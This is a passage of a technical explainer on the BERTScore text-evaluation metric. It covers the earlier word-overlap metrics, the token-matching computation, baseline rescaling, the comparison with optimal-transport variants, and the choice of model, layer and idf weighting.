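# BERTScore: how it scores generated text, why it became standard, and which errors it misses

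## Reference texts, word-overlap scores and contextual embeddings

BERTScore is an automatic metric for machine-generated text. It compares the text piece by piece with one that a person wrote for the same purpose, and scores how close the two are in meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *BERTScore* for translations and image captions, and researchers now use it for most kinds of generated text. It is named after BERT, the Google language model used to make the comparison. BERTScore's best-known weakness is that a text can contradict the human-written one and still score high.

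The machine's text is called the candidate, and the human's text is called the reference. In translation, the reference is a translator's version of the same source sentence; in summarization, it is a person's summary of the same article. People often grade candidates directly for a final verdict, but this is too slow for routine development. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know immediately whether each change had helped. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple large-scale manual evaluation of summaries would take more than 3,000 hours. Human grades also apply only to the texts that the graders read, whereas a reference can be reused to evaluate every later version of every system.

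The drawback of this shortcut is that a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator with their own metric, which runs from 0 to 1. The same translator got 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, because four references gave more wordings to match.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE both count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. By this measure, the candidate "the the the the the the the" has perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat", because "the" occurs in the reference. To prevent this, BLEU clips each word's count to its highest count in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

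Very short candidates are the other loophole, since "of the" can match perfectly and still leave out nearly everything. BLEU therefore multiplies the precisions by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for runs of *n* words, $c$ the total length of the candidates and $r$ the total length of the references. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so the whole score is zero if any of them is zero. This happens often when scoring a single sentence but rarely over a few hundred, and Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU only for averages over a whole test set.

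ROUGE-N, which Lin built for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin showed why order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only one two-word sequence with it, "the gunman", so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that swaps killer and victim.

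*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) also matches words that aren't identical. It pairs words from the two texts in stages, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses. Each word can be in only one pair. The metric calculates precision $P$ and recall $R$ from these pairs and combines them as $10PR/(R+9P)$, which gives recall most of the weight. It then lowers the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered. The fraction removed is $0.5\,(\text{chunks}/\text{matches})^3$, where a chunk is a stretch of matched words that are adjacent in both texts.

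Zhang and colleagues opened their case for BERTScore with an example that defeats word matching. The reference is "people like foreign cars". One candidate, "consumers prefer imported cars", is a fair paraphrase. The other, "people like visiting places abroad", is about holidays. BLEU and METEOR both give the higher score to the holidays, and the arithmetic shows why:

| | people like visiting places abroad | consumers prefer imported cars |
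|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | people, like | cars |
| BLEU, runs of one and two words only | 0.32 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall of single words) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| METEOR, 2005 formula | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Standard BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words, gives both candidates zero because neither shares a three-word run with the reference. METEOR's synonym matching doesn't help enough here. The figure of 0.13 assumes that its dictionary links none of the differing words. If it linked "prefer" to "like", the paraphrase would score 0.25, still well below the score for the sentence about holidays. "Consumers" and "people" aren't strict synonyms, and neither are "imported" and "foreign", but each pair means nearly the same thing in a sentence about buying cars.

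### From words to vectors

Handling the example requires a graded measure of similarity, which embeddings provide. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits a word that isn't in it into smaller pieces that are.

Older embeddings were static, meaning each word had the same vector in every sentence. "Like" therefore had the same vector in "people like foreign cars" and "a car like mine". A contextual embedding depends on the words around the token, so the two uses get different vectors.

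BERT learns to produce such vectors by predicting missing words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts each original token from the words on both sides. Training replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a marker for a missing word, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Because the marker never occurs when people later use the model, the random and unchanged tokens are included so that BERT also forms useful vectors for ordinary, visible words. BERTScore depends on this, since its input has no missing words. BERT also learns to predict whether one stretch of text followed another in the original document. The larger of its two main versions passes each token through 24 layers, each of which produces a vector of 1,024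 numbers.

RoBERTa is the same kind of model as BERT, with a better training procedure. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They used over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, chose new gaps each time a passage was repeated, dropped the next-passage exercise because it proved unnecessary, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues recommended the large version of RoBERTa for scoring English.

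Neither training method teaches the model to recognize whether two sentences agree. In the gap-filling task, the model learns which words fit a context, and opposites often fit the same one. For example, both "up" and "down" can complete "the price went ___". This is probably part of why BERTScore has trouble with negation.

To compare two vectors, BERTScore and most of its relatives use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

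$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Because a token's contextual embedding depends on the words around it, comparing two tokens' embeddings also partly compares the sentences they appear in.

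### The metrics that BERTScore built on

Scoring text by matching word vectors was not new in 2019. Zhang and colleagues credited greedy matching to a 2005 paper by Courtney Corley and Rada Mihalcea on text similarity. In greedy matching, each token pairs with its most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already matched. The method is simple and fast, but it lacks the protection against repeated words that clipping gave BLEU. With static vectors, all seven copies of "the" in the candidate above would pair with the same "the" in the reference and earn full precision, so only recall would show that the candidate is poor.

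Word Mover's Distance, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives each word a weight. It moves the weight from one text's words to the other's so that the total distance between their vectors, scaled by the weight moved, is as small as possible. Each word can receive only a limited amount of weight, so seven words cannot all be matched to the same one.

The closest earlier metric is YiSi-1, a translation metric from Chi-kiu Lo and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council. It already combined word vectors, a simple matching step and extra weight for informative words. BERTScore's main change was to replace static vectors with contextual ones and use no grammar parser. Others had the same idea at about the same time. Soon after the BERTScore preprint, Wei Zhao and colleagues published a metric that combined contextual vectors with earth mover's distance, and Lo adapted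 YiSi-1 to use BERT. BERTScore is therefore best seen as the simplest of several related metrics.

### How researchers judge a metric

A metric is a substitute for human graders, so it is usually tested by how well its scores agree with theirs. Researchers collect human ratings for a set of texts, compute the metric on the same texts, and correlate the two. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. It takes the size of differences into account, and a few extreme points can inflate it. Kendall correlation depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the humans rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

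A metric's correlation with human judgments depends heavily on what the items are. At segment level, each item is one text, usually a sentence or a paragraph. At system level, each item is a whole translation or summarization system, with its scores averaged over many texts. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single scores, so system-level correlations are far higher. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, Banerjee and Lavie reported a Pearson correlation of 0.964 for METEOR across seven systems, against 0.817 for BLEU. On single sentences from the same set, METEOR's correlation was 0.331. A metric that is good at comparing two systems can therefore still be poor at judging a single sentence.

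High system-level correlations can also be easy to get. BLEU's first evaluation gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with two panels of human judges, but it compared five "systems", two of which were human translators. The gap in quality between human and machine translation in 2002 probably explains much of the correlation. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, lists a perfect system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 for BERTScore on both tasks, but it also lists 1.00 for plain BLEU. Every figure for a single task in that list is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, which is what one would see if each ranking held just three systems and therefore three pairs, too few for a perfect correlation to be strong evidence.

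The largest regular test of this kind is the metrics shared task, held since 2008 at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers collect translations from many systems, along with human ratings of those translations. Developers submit their metrics' scores for the same translations, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well they agree with the human ratings. The BERTScore paper used the 2018 edition, which included 149 translation systems, as its main test.

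By 2025 the task covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 systems each (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation and then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"). For two pairs, the rating was based on the errors alone, generally with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The organisers had also stopped using plain correlations. At system level, they now check whether the metric and the raters support the same statistical conclusion about which of two systems is better. At segment level, they compare only translations of the same source text, with an allowance for ties. Correlations from 2018 and agreement scores from 2025 are therefore not on the same scale.

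The latest edition of WMT (2026) put the detection of individual errors first and kept quality scores as one of two further subtasks. Its references now come from machine translations that someone has corrected, or from synthetic generation and selection. This matters for a metric that compares a candidate with a reference, because a corrected machine translation may well stay close in wording to the output of the system that drafted it.

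### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

A rating of overall quality mixes fluency, completeness and accuracy. Whether a candidate is true, given that the reference is true, is a narrower question, and the field of natural language inference (NLI) has three labels for it. One text entails another if its truth guarantees the other's truth. It contradicts the other if both cannot be true together. If it leaves the matter open, the pair is neutral. Take as reference "The patient took two tablets before breakfast":

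| Candidate | Relation to the reference | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The patient took a tablet before breakfast. | Entailment | 5 of 7 |
| The patient took nothing before breakfast. | Contradiction | 5 of 6 |
| The patient felt better after breakfast. | Neutral | 3 of 6 |

The contradiction scores highest on word overlap. A stemmer that matches "tablet" with "tablets" would raise the entailed sentence's score to 6 of 7, putting it slightly ahead. Entailment also has a direction. "Two tablets" entails "a tablet" but not the reverse, whereas the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order.

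A model like BERT can learn to assign these labels from examples that people have labelled. After further training on 392,000 labelled sentence pairs, Devlin and colleagues' large BERT model labelled 86.7% of new pairs correctly. The RoBERTa model that Zhang and colleagues recommended for English was not trained on labelled pairs like these.

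## Computing the score step by step

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token in the reference and candidate texts into a vector. It then measures how similar each reference token is to each candidate token and averages the best matches. This basic comparison takes fewer than ten lines of code in modern_bert_score, a newer Python version of the metric.

### From text to vectors

The software first splits each text into tokens with the chosen model's tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing repeated spaces beforehand because RoBERTa's tokenizer turns them into extra tokens. Tokenizing also adds one marker at the start of the text and another at the end. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including the two markers, so the software cuts off anything after the text's 510th token, and that part has no effect on the score.

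The model then processes the candidate and the reference separately, so neither text affects the other's vectors. RoBERTa-large produces 24 layers of vectors, and BERTScore uses only the 17th, whose scores agreed best with human ratings when Zhang and colleagues compared layers.

Next, the software divides each vector by its length, so every vector has length 1. The denominator of the cosine formula is then 1, and the cosine similarity of two vectors equals their inner product, which is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results.

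### Matching the tokens

Take the reference "prices rose sharply" and the candidate "costs went up steeply". They have no word in common, so BLEU and ROUGE both give the candidate zero. BERTScore fills a matrix with the similarity of every possible pair. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token:

| | costs | went | up | steeply | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
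| **prices** | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| **rose** | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| **sharply** | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 | |

Each row maximum is a reference token's best match in the candidate, and the average of these is recall. Each column maximum is a candidate token's best match in the reference, and the average of these is precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity in row $i$ and column $j$, $m$ for the number of reference tokens and $n$ for the number of candidate tokens. In this notation, the scores that Zhang and colleagues defined are:

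$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the example:

$$R=\frac{0.86+0.78+0.84}{3}=0.827,\qquad P=\frac{0.86+0.74+0.78+0.84}{4}=0.805,\qquad F=0.816$$

Greedy matching allows both "went" and "up" to match "rose". This is useful here because "went up" means "rose", and one-to-one matching would leave one of the two words unmatched. The pairs also depend on the direction of matching. In the recall calculation, "rose" pairs with "up", so "went" counts towards precision but not recall.

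The same example shows that repetition can lower the score only slightly. Suppose the candidate were "costs went up up up up steeply", and each extra "up" had the same similarities as the first and left the other vectors unchanged, though in a real model they would shift somewhat. Recall would stay at 0.827, precision would fall only to 0.794, and F1 would drop from 0.816 to 0.810.

Swapping the candidate and the reference transposes the similarity matrix, which exchanges precision and recall. Unweighted F1 is therefore the same whichever text is used as the reference. If a candidate has several references, the software scores it against each one and keeps the highest score. BLEU instead combines matches from different references into one score.

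Programs that compute BERTScore differ in how they treat the start and end markers. According to de Langen (2024), in *speechbrain.utils.bertscore module*, the original software lets an ordinary word match a marker in the other text, while his version for the SpeechBrain speech toolkit ignores markers by default. modern_bert_score removes them too. Allowing these matches can raise a score but never lower it, because each maximum is then taken over more options. These matches probably also explain a bug, since fixed, in which the original software gave an empty candidate a recall above zero, because only the markers were left to match.

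A system's score on a test set is normally the average of its sentence scores, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. De Langen also offers averaging over tokens, which can give a different score. If a 5-token reference has a recall of 0.95 and a 45-token reference has 0.85, the average over sentences is 0.90 and the average over tokens is 0.86.

### Giving rare tokens more weight

In the plain version, "the" counts as much as "sharply". Idf weighting, which is optional, gives more weight to tokens that occur in few of the references. "Idf" stands for inverse document frequency, and each reference sentence counts as one document. With $M$ references $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$, the weight of a token $w$ is

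$$\operatorname{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big[w\in x^{(i)}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the token occurs in that reference and 0 if it doesn't. The sum simply counts the references that contain the token. If $u_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th reference token, recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{idf}}=\frac{\sum_{i}u_i\,\max_{j}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}u_i}$$

Suppose "prices", "rose" and "sharply" have weights of 2, 1 and 3. These would fit a set of market reports in which about 14% of the references contain "prices", 37% contain "rose" and 5% contain "sharply". Recall is then

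$$R_{\text{idf}}=\frac{2(0.86)+1(0.78)+3(0.84)}{6}=0.837$$

Recall rises from 0.827 because "rose", the token with the weakest match, now has the least weight. Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens, whose weights also come from the references. If "costs", "went", "up" and "steeply" had weights of 2, 1, 1 and 3, precision would be 0.823 and F1 would be 0.830.

The weights depend only on the references, so they are the same for every system scored on a given test set. A candidate token that occurs in no reference would require the logarithm of zero, and Zhang and colleagues added one to the counts to avoid this. In modern_bert_score, a token found in $c$ references has the weight $\log\frac{M+1}{c+1}$, which gives an unseen token the highest possible weight, $\log(M+1)$. In the precision calculation, a word that no reference contains therefore counts for more than any other,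 whether it is a mistranslated name or an apt synonym.

Idf weighting breaks down on very small test sets. With a single reference, each of its tokens occurs in one document out of one and has a weight of $\log(2/2)=0$, so weighted recall is zero divided by zero. modern_bert_score replaces the undefined F1 with 0, so even an exact copy of the reference would score 0. Idf weighting is on by default in de Langen's version and off in TorchMetrics, according to Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the library's manual page.

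### Why raw scores are so high, and how rescaling spreads them out

Raw BERTScores occupy only a small part of cosine similarity's range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of BERTScore's creators that accompanies the software, reports that scores with RoBERTa-large are typically between 0.85 and 0.95. A newcomer might think 0.88 is a good score, although it is near the bottom of that range.

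Zhang and colleagues suggested that the narrow range may come from the geometry of the embeddings. If a model's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. Greedy matching raises scores further because each token contributes the highest similarity in its row or column, which is usually well above the average.

To find out what a worthless match scores, they drew sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and paired them at random. The baseline $b$ is the average BERTScore of one million such pairs, whose BLEU is around zero. (The software note describes half a million pairs, but either number is ample for a stable average.) Rescaling then moves the baseline to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1:

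$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

The same formula applies to precision and recall. The paper lists both raw and rescaled scores for several translation systems, so a reader can recover the baseline by solving for it:

$$b=\frac{F-\hat{F}}{1-\hat{F}}=\frac{0.9433-0.6642}{1-0.6642}\approx 0.831$$

These figures belong to LightConv, a German-to-English system. The paper's text says that a smaller BERT model produced them, but the settings code printed alongside is for RoBERTa-large. Other rows use a multilingual BERT model and have much lower baselines:

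| Translation task and system | Model behind BERTScore | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, LightConv | RoBERTa-large | 0.9433 | 0.6642 | 0.831 |
| English to German, Transformer-big | Multilingual BERT | 0.8674 | 0.6558 | 0.615 |
| English to French, Transformer-big | Multilingual BERT | 0.8899 | 0.7061 | 0.625 |

LightConv's raw score is 0.076 higher than the English-to-German system's, but the rescaled scores differ by less than 0.01. Most of the raw gap came from the choice of language model. Raw scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same model. The baseline also shifts slightly with the language. In the invented example, the F1 of 0.816 would become 0.52 with the multilingual model's German baseline and −0.09 with RoBERTa-large's English one. A negative score means that the pair scored below the baseline, which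 is the average for random pairs.

Rescaling cannot change a ranking. For two texts A and B with the same baseline,

$$\hat{F}_A-\hat{F}_B=\frac{F_A-F_B}{1-b}$$

and since $b$ is less than 1, the difference keeps its sign. The paper's three German-to-English systems have raw F1 scores of 0.9433, 0.9438 and 0.9440, and rescaled scores of 0.6642, 0.6672 and 0.6681, in the same order. Pearson and Kendall correlations with human ratings don't change either, because neither depends on where a scale starts or how large its units are. With RoBERTa-large, rescaling makes every difference about six times larger, but it does the same to the noise. A gap between two systems is no more significant after rescaling than before.

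The guarantee holds only if F1 is computed from raw precision and recall and then rescaled with its own baseline. The software does this, storing separate baselines for precision, recall and F1. Rescaling precision and recall before combining them could reverse a ranking. Suppose every baseline is 0.83, and one text has precision and recall of 0.90 while another has precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.96. The second has the slightly higher raw F1, 0.902 against 0.900. After rescaling, its precision is only 0.12 and its recall 0.76, and their harmonic mean is 0.20, against 0.41 for the first text. An imbalance lowers the harmonic mean a lot when the values are near zero but very little when they are near 0.9, which is why raw F1 is nearly a plain average of precision and recall.

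Rescaling is also optional, and Lightning AI lists it as off by default. A BERTScore of 0.9 reported for English without further details is probably raw. The baseline may have changed. In the software note, rescaling lowers the average score for German-to-English translations from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a baseline of 0.838 for the same model and layer, not 0.831.

### Greedy matching or optimal transport?

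The best-known alternative to greedy matching is MoverScore, which applies Word Mover's Distance to contextual embeddings. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, made the weights in each text add up to 1 and defined the distance as the cost of the cheapest plan for moving them:

$$\min_{F\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_j F_{ij}=f_i,\quad\sum_i F_{ij}=\hat{f}_j$$

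Here $F_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from reference token $i$ to candidate token $j$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are the two tokens' vectors, and $f_i$ and $\hat{f}_j$ are their weights. The first condition requires that all of $f_i$ leaves each reference token, and the second that exactly $\hat{f}_j$ arrives at each candidate token. This is an optimal transport problem.

The worked example shows the effect of the two conditions. To keep the numbers comparable, give all tokens in a text equal weight and look for the plan with the highest average cosine instead of the lowest distance. Each of the three reference tokens then has 4 twelfths to send, and each of the four candidate tokens has room for 3. The best plan, in twelfths, is:

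| | costs | went | up | steeply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **prices** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **rose** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **sharply** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

After matching all of the weight on "costs", "prices" has one twelfth left, which must go to "went" at a similarity of 0.52. A twelfth from "sharply" must likewise go to "up", at 0.58. The average similarity is 0.77, lower than both BERTScore's precision (0.805) and its recall (0.827).

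With the same weights and similarities, transport can never score higher than precision or recall. Greedy matching solves the transport problem with one of its two conditions removed, and removing a condition can't lower the best score. If we drop the second condition, each reference token can send all its weight to its best match, which gives recall, and dropping only the first gives precision. Zhao and colleagues proved that BERTScore's precision and recall can each be written as a mover distance with a fixed plan and no optimization. They also described BERTScore's matching as one-to-one, which isn't quite right, since "went" and "up" can both match "rose".

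Transport looks too strict in this example, since it penalizes a good paraphrase for using four words instead of three. It does better on repetition. For "costs went up up up up steeply", under the same assumptions as before, the transport score falls from 0.77 to 0.71, while BERTScore's F1 falls by only 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the stricter matching brings scores closer to human ratings. MoverScore also differs from BERTScore in other ways, so they added its features one at a time and compared the two kinds of matching at each stage. The main features were:

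- idf weights, computed separately for candidates and references;
- a BERT model with further training on natural language inference;
- vectors that combine the last five layers through their average, minimum and maximum;
- the removal of punctuation and of all but the first piece of each split word.

The test used 560 translations into English from each of seven languages, taken from the 2017 WMT metrics task, and a 12-layer BERT model. Transport came in two versions, one that moves single words and one that moves two-word sequences. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings for the plainest setting and for the one with all of MoverScore's features:

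| Source language | Plain: greedy F1 | Plain: transport, words | Plain: transport, word pairs | All features: greedy F1 | All features: transport, words | All features: transport, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.659 | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.679 |
| German | 0.680 | 0.655 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Finnish | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
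| Latvian | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| Turkish | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Chinese | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.738 |

Transport gave no consistent gain over greedy matching. Across all nine settings and seven languages, greedy matching did better than the better of the two transport versions in 39 of 63 comparisons, worse in 23 and the same in one. It did better in every setting for German, Latvian and Russian, and worse in every setting for Turkish. None of the gaps was larger than 0.021. The extra training on inference helped more consistently, raising the correlation for all seven languages under both kinds of matching when added to the idf weights.

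BERTScore's creators ran this comparison, so they had an interest in the result. But they used the MoverScore team's released model and reproduced that team's published figures for every language except Finnish and Latvian, for which the released code was incomplete. Without those two languages, greedy matching wins 26 comparisons, loses 18 and ties one. This is good evidence that transport isn't needed for scoring ordinary translations. The evidence is weaker for texts with heavy repetition, where the two methods differ most, because such texts are probably rare in this test set.

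To explain the near-tie, Mussabayev (2024) hypothesizes in *WRDScore* that greedy matching may already capture much of what transport is meant to add, because contextual vectors carry information about the whole sentence. This is plausible, but Mussabayev didn't test it.

WRDScore is a hybrid that uses greedy matching for precision and transport for recall. Mussabayev tested it on 150 pairs of names for pieces of Java code, which programmers had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Its mean squared error against those ratings was 0.068, compared with 0.277 for BERTScore and 0.082 for ROUGE-1. This doesn't show that transport matches tokens better, because the test measured how far each score was from the human rating, not whether the two were correlated. If the BERTScores were raw, their high floor alone would produce a large error on every pair that the programmers rated as dissimilar, even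 if BERTScore ranked all the pairs correctly.

### Running time

Greedy matching is also simpler to compute, since it needs only the largest number in each row and column, while optimal transport requires solving an optimization problem for every pair of texts. Most of BERTScore's computation is running the language model. Zhang and colleagues measured 192.5 candidate-reference pairs per second on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. A test set of 2,998 sentences took 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for SacreBLEU, a common program for computing BLEU. At that speed, BERTScore would take just under nine minutes to score 100,000 pairs. The calculation is much slower without a graphics card, which the software's documentation describes as usually necessary.

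## Choosing the model, layer, weighting and variant

Users of BERTScore have to choose a language model, one of its layers, whether to use idf weights, and whether to report precision, recall or F1. The software has a default model, layer and weighting, and returns all three scores. Zhang and colleagues found no configuration that clearly outperformed the others. Most of these choices make little difference for translations into English. For image captions and summaries, the choice between recall and F1 can determine whether the score follows human judgment.

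### The language model

If the user gives only a language, the software picks the model. It uses RoBERTa-large for English, SciBERT for scientific English, separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and a multilingual BERT for everything else. It supports about 130 models, and in its documentation Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing the default with deberta-xlarge-mnli, or with deberta-large-mnli if speed matters. DeBERTa is a later model from Microsoft based on BERT, and "mnli" means the model was further trained on natural language inference.

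The advice rests on correlations with human ratings of translations into English from WMT's 2016 edition. The developers chose each model's layer on the same data, so their ranking of models isn't an independent test. It is also getting old. The current release, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), dates from February 2023, before many newer encoders existed. (An encoder is a model that, like BERT, turns a text into vectors.)

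Separate evidence suggests that training on inference helps. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) reran BERTScore, MoverScore and BaryScore, another transport-based metric, on translations from 2015 and 2016. When all three used the same BERT model, their average correlations in a given year differed by at most 0.013. Replacing that model with one trained on inference raised the correlations of MoverScore and BaryScore by 0.016 to 0.035. Chen and colleagues didn't try this with BERTScore, but Zhang and colleagues had found that it gained from this training when they compared it with MoverScore. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than the choice between greedy matching and transport. Eger also co-wrote the MoverScore paper, so he had no obvious interest in this result.

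The best available test of newer encoders gives no simple rule for choosing one. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Native-level speakers of each language labelled the 12,500 comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers then scored the comments against the original ones using BERTScore with 39 encoders, including ModernBERT, DeBERTa-v3, single-language models and models trained on program code.

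To compare encoders whose scores have different ranges, Katzy and colleagues divided each range into bands for the three labels and measured how well the bands agreed with the human labels. Multilingual, single-language and code models did about equally well on average, but results varied widely within each group. Feeding the encoder the whole program while scoring only the comment's tokens raised agreement for some encoders and lowered it for others, with an average change of zero.

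The 39 encoders didn't include deberta-xlarge-mnli or RoBERTa-large, so the test neither supports nor undermines the documentation's advice. For ordinary English prose, deberta-xlarge-mnli is still a reasonable choice. For unusual text, it is safer to have people rate a few hundred examples and see which model's scores best match their ratings.

### The layer

Zhang and colleagues computed F1 from every layer of each model and kept the layer that agreed best with human ratings of single translations. For the Chinese model they used 2017 data, because the 2016 set had no translations from English into Chinese. Some of the results:

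| Model | Layers | Layer used |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 9 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 18 |
| BERT for Chinese | 12 | 8 |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on inference | 24 | 19 |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 5 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 7 |

Agreement dropped sharply in the final layers of every model, probably because these layers specialize in the training task of predicting missing tokens, at the expense of general information about meaning. The best layer of the BERT and RoBERTa models is between two thirds and five sixths of the way up. XLNet, which is trained differently, does best below the halfway point, so a rule of thumb from one model family can fail in another.

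Users who load their own model have to specify which layer to use, and the software includes a script for finding the best one. Some of the built-in layer choices are guesses. According to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, the developers chose the ninth layer for SciBERT without tuning it, because BERT-base uses that layer.

Middle layers are less reliable on text with many typing errors. In *Layer or Representation Space*, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) added character-level noise to texts and compared BERTScore with human ratings. The version of the metric with the highest correlation on standard test sets could have the lowest once the noise increased. Vectors from the first layer were more robust to the noise, and those from models that read text character by character instead of in word pieces were the most robust. The first layer probably does better because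 a misspelled word usually breaks into odd fragments, which each further layer mixes into the vectors of the surrounding words. Machine-generated text seldom contains many spelling mistakes, so the default layer suits most uses, but the finding matters more when references come from social media or scanned documents.

### Idf weighting

In translation, giving rare tokens more weight has almost no effect on agreement with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared F1 with and without idf weights on individual translations in 14 language directions from WMT 2018. The weights raised the Kendall correlation in five directions, lowered it in eight and left it the same in one. No change was larger than 0.009.

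The system-level results for Turkish to English are not a good reason to turn idf weights on or off. The weights raised the Pearson correlation of F1 from 0.499 to 0.826, but this was over only five systems. When Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems by picking each sentence's translation at random from one of the real systems, the weights lowered the correlation from 0.760 to 0.453.

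The main evidence for idf weighting comes from image captions. On the COCO captions described below, it raised the correlation of recall with one measure of human judgment from 0.888 to 0.917, and with another from 0.863 to 0.889. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people care more about content words. In "a man on a horse", three of the five words are "a" or "on", and without weights they count for more than half of the score. Both measures cover the same 12 captioning systems, so the two gains are not fully independent evidence.

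The idf weights also depend on the texts they come from. Chen and colleagues recomputed them from four random collections of 2,000 English segments, and for BERTScore these worked almost as well as the original weights. So when a test set is too small to supply its own weights, it is sensible to take them from a larger collection of similar text. For languages other than English, Chen and colleagues found the benefit of idf weighting much less stable.

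A more drastic step is to remove very common words, known as stopwords, before matching. Chen and colleagues tried three stopword lists and found that removal mostly reduced agreement with human ratings. In English and Chinese, BERTScore was much more sensitive to stopword removal than MoverScore. Many stopword lists include "not", so removing stopwords can also delete a negation.

### Precision, recall or F1

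Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation because it did well in nearly every setting, whereas precision was best in some settings and recall in others. Their results for other tasks are less favourable to F1.

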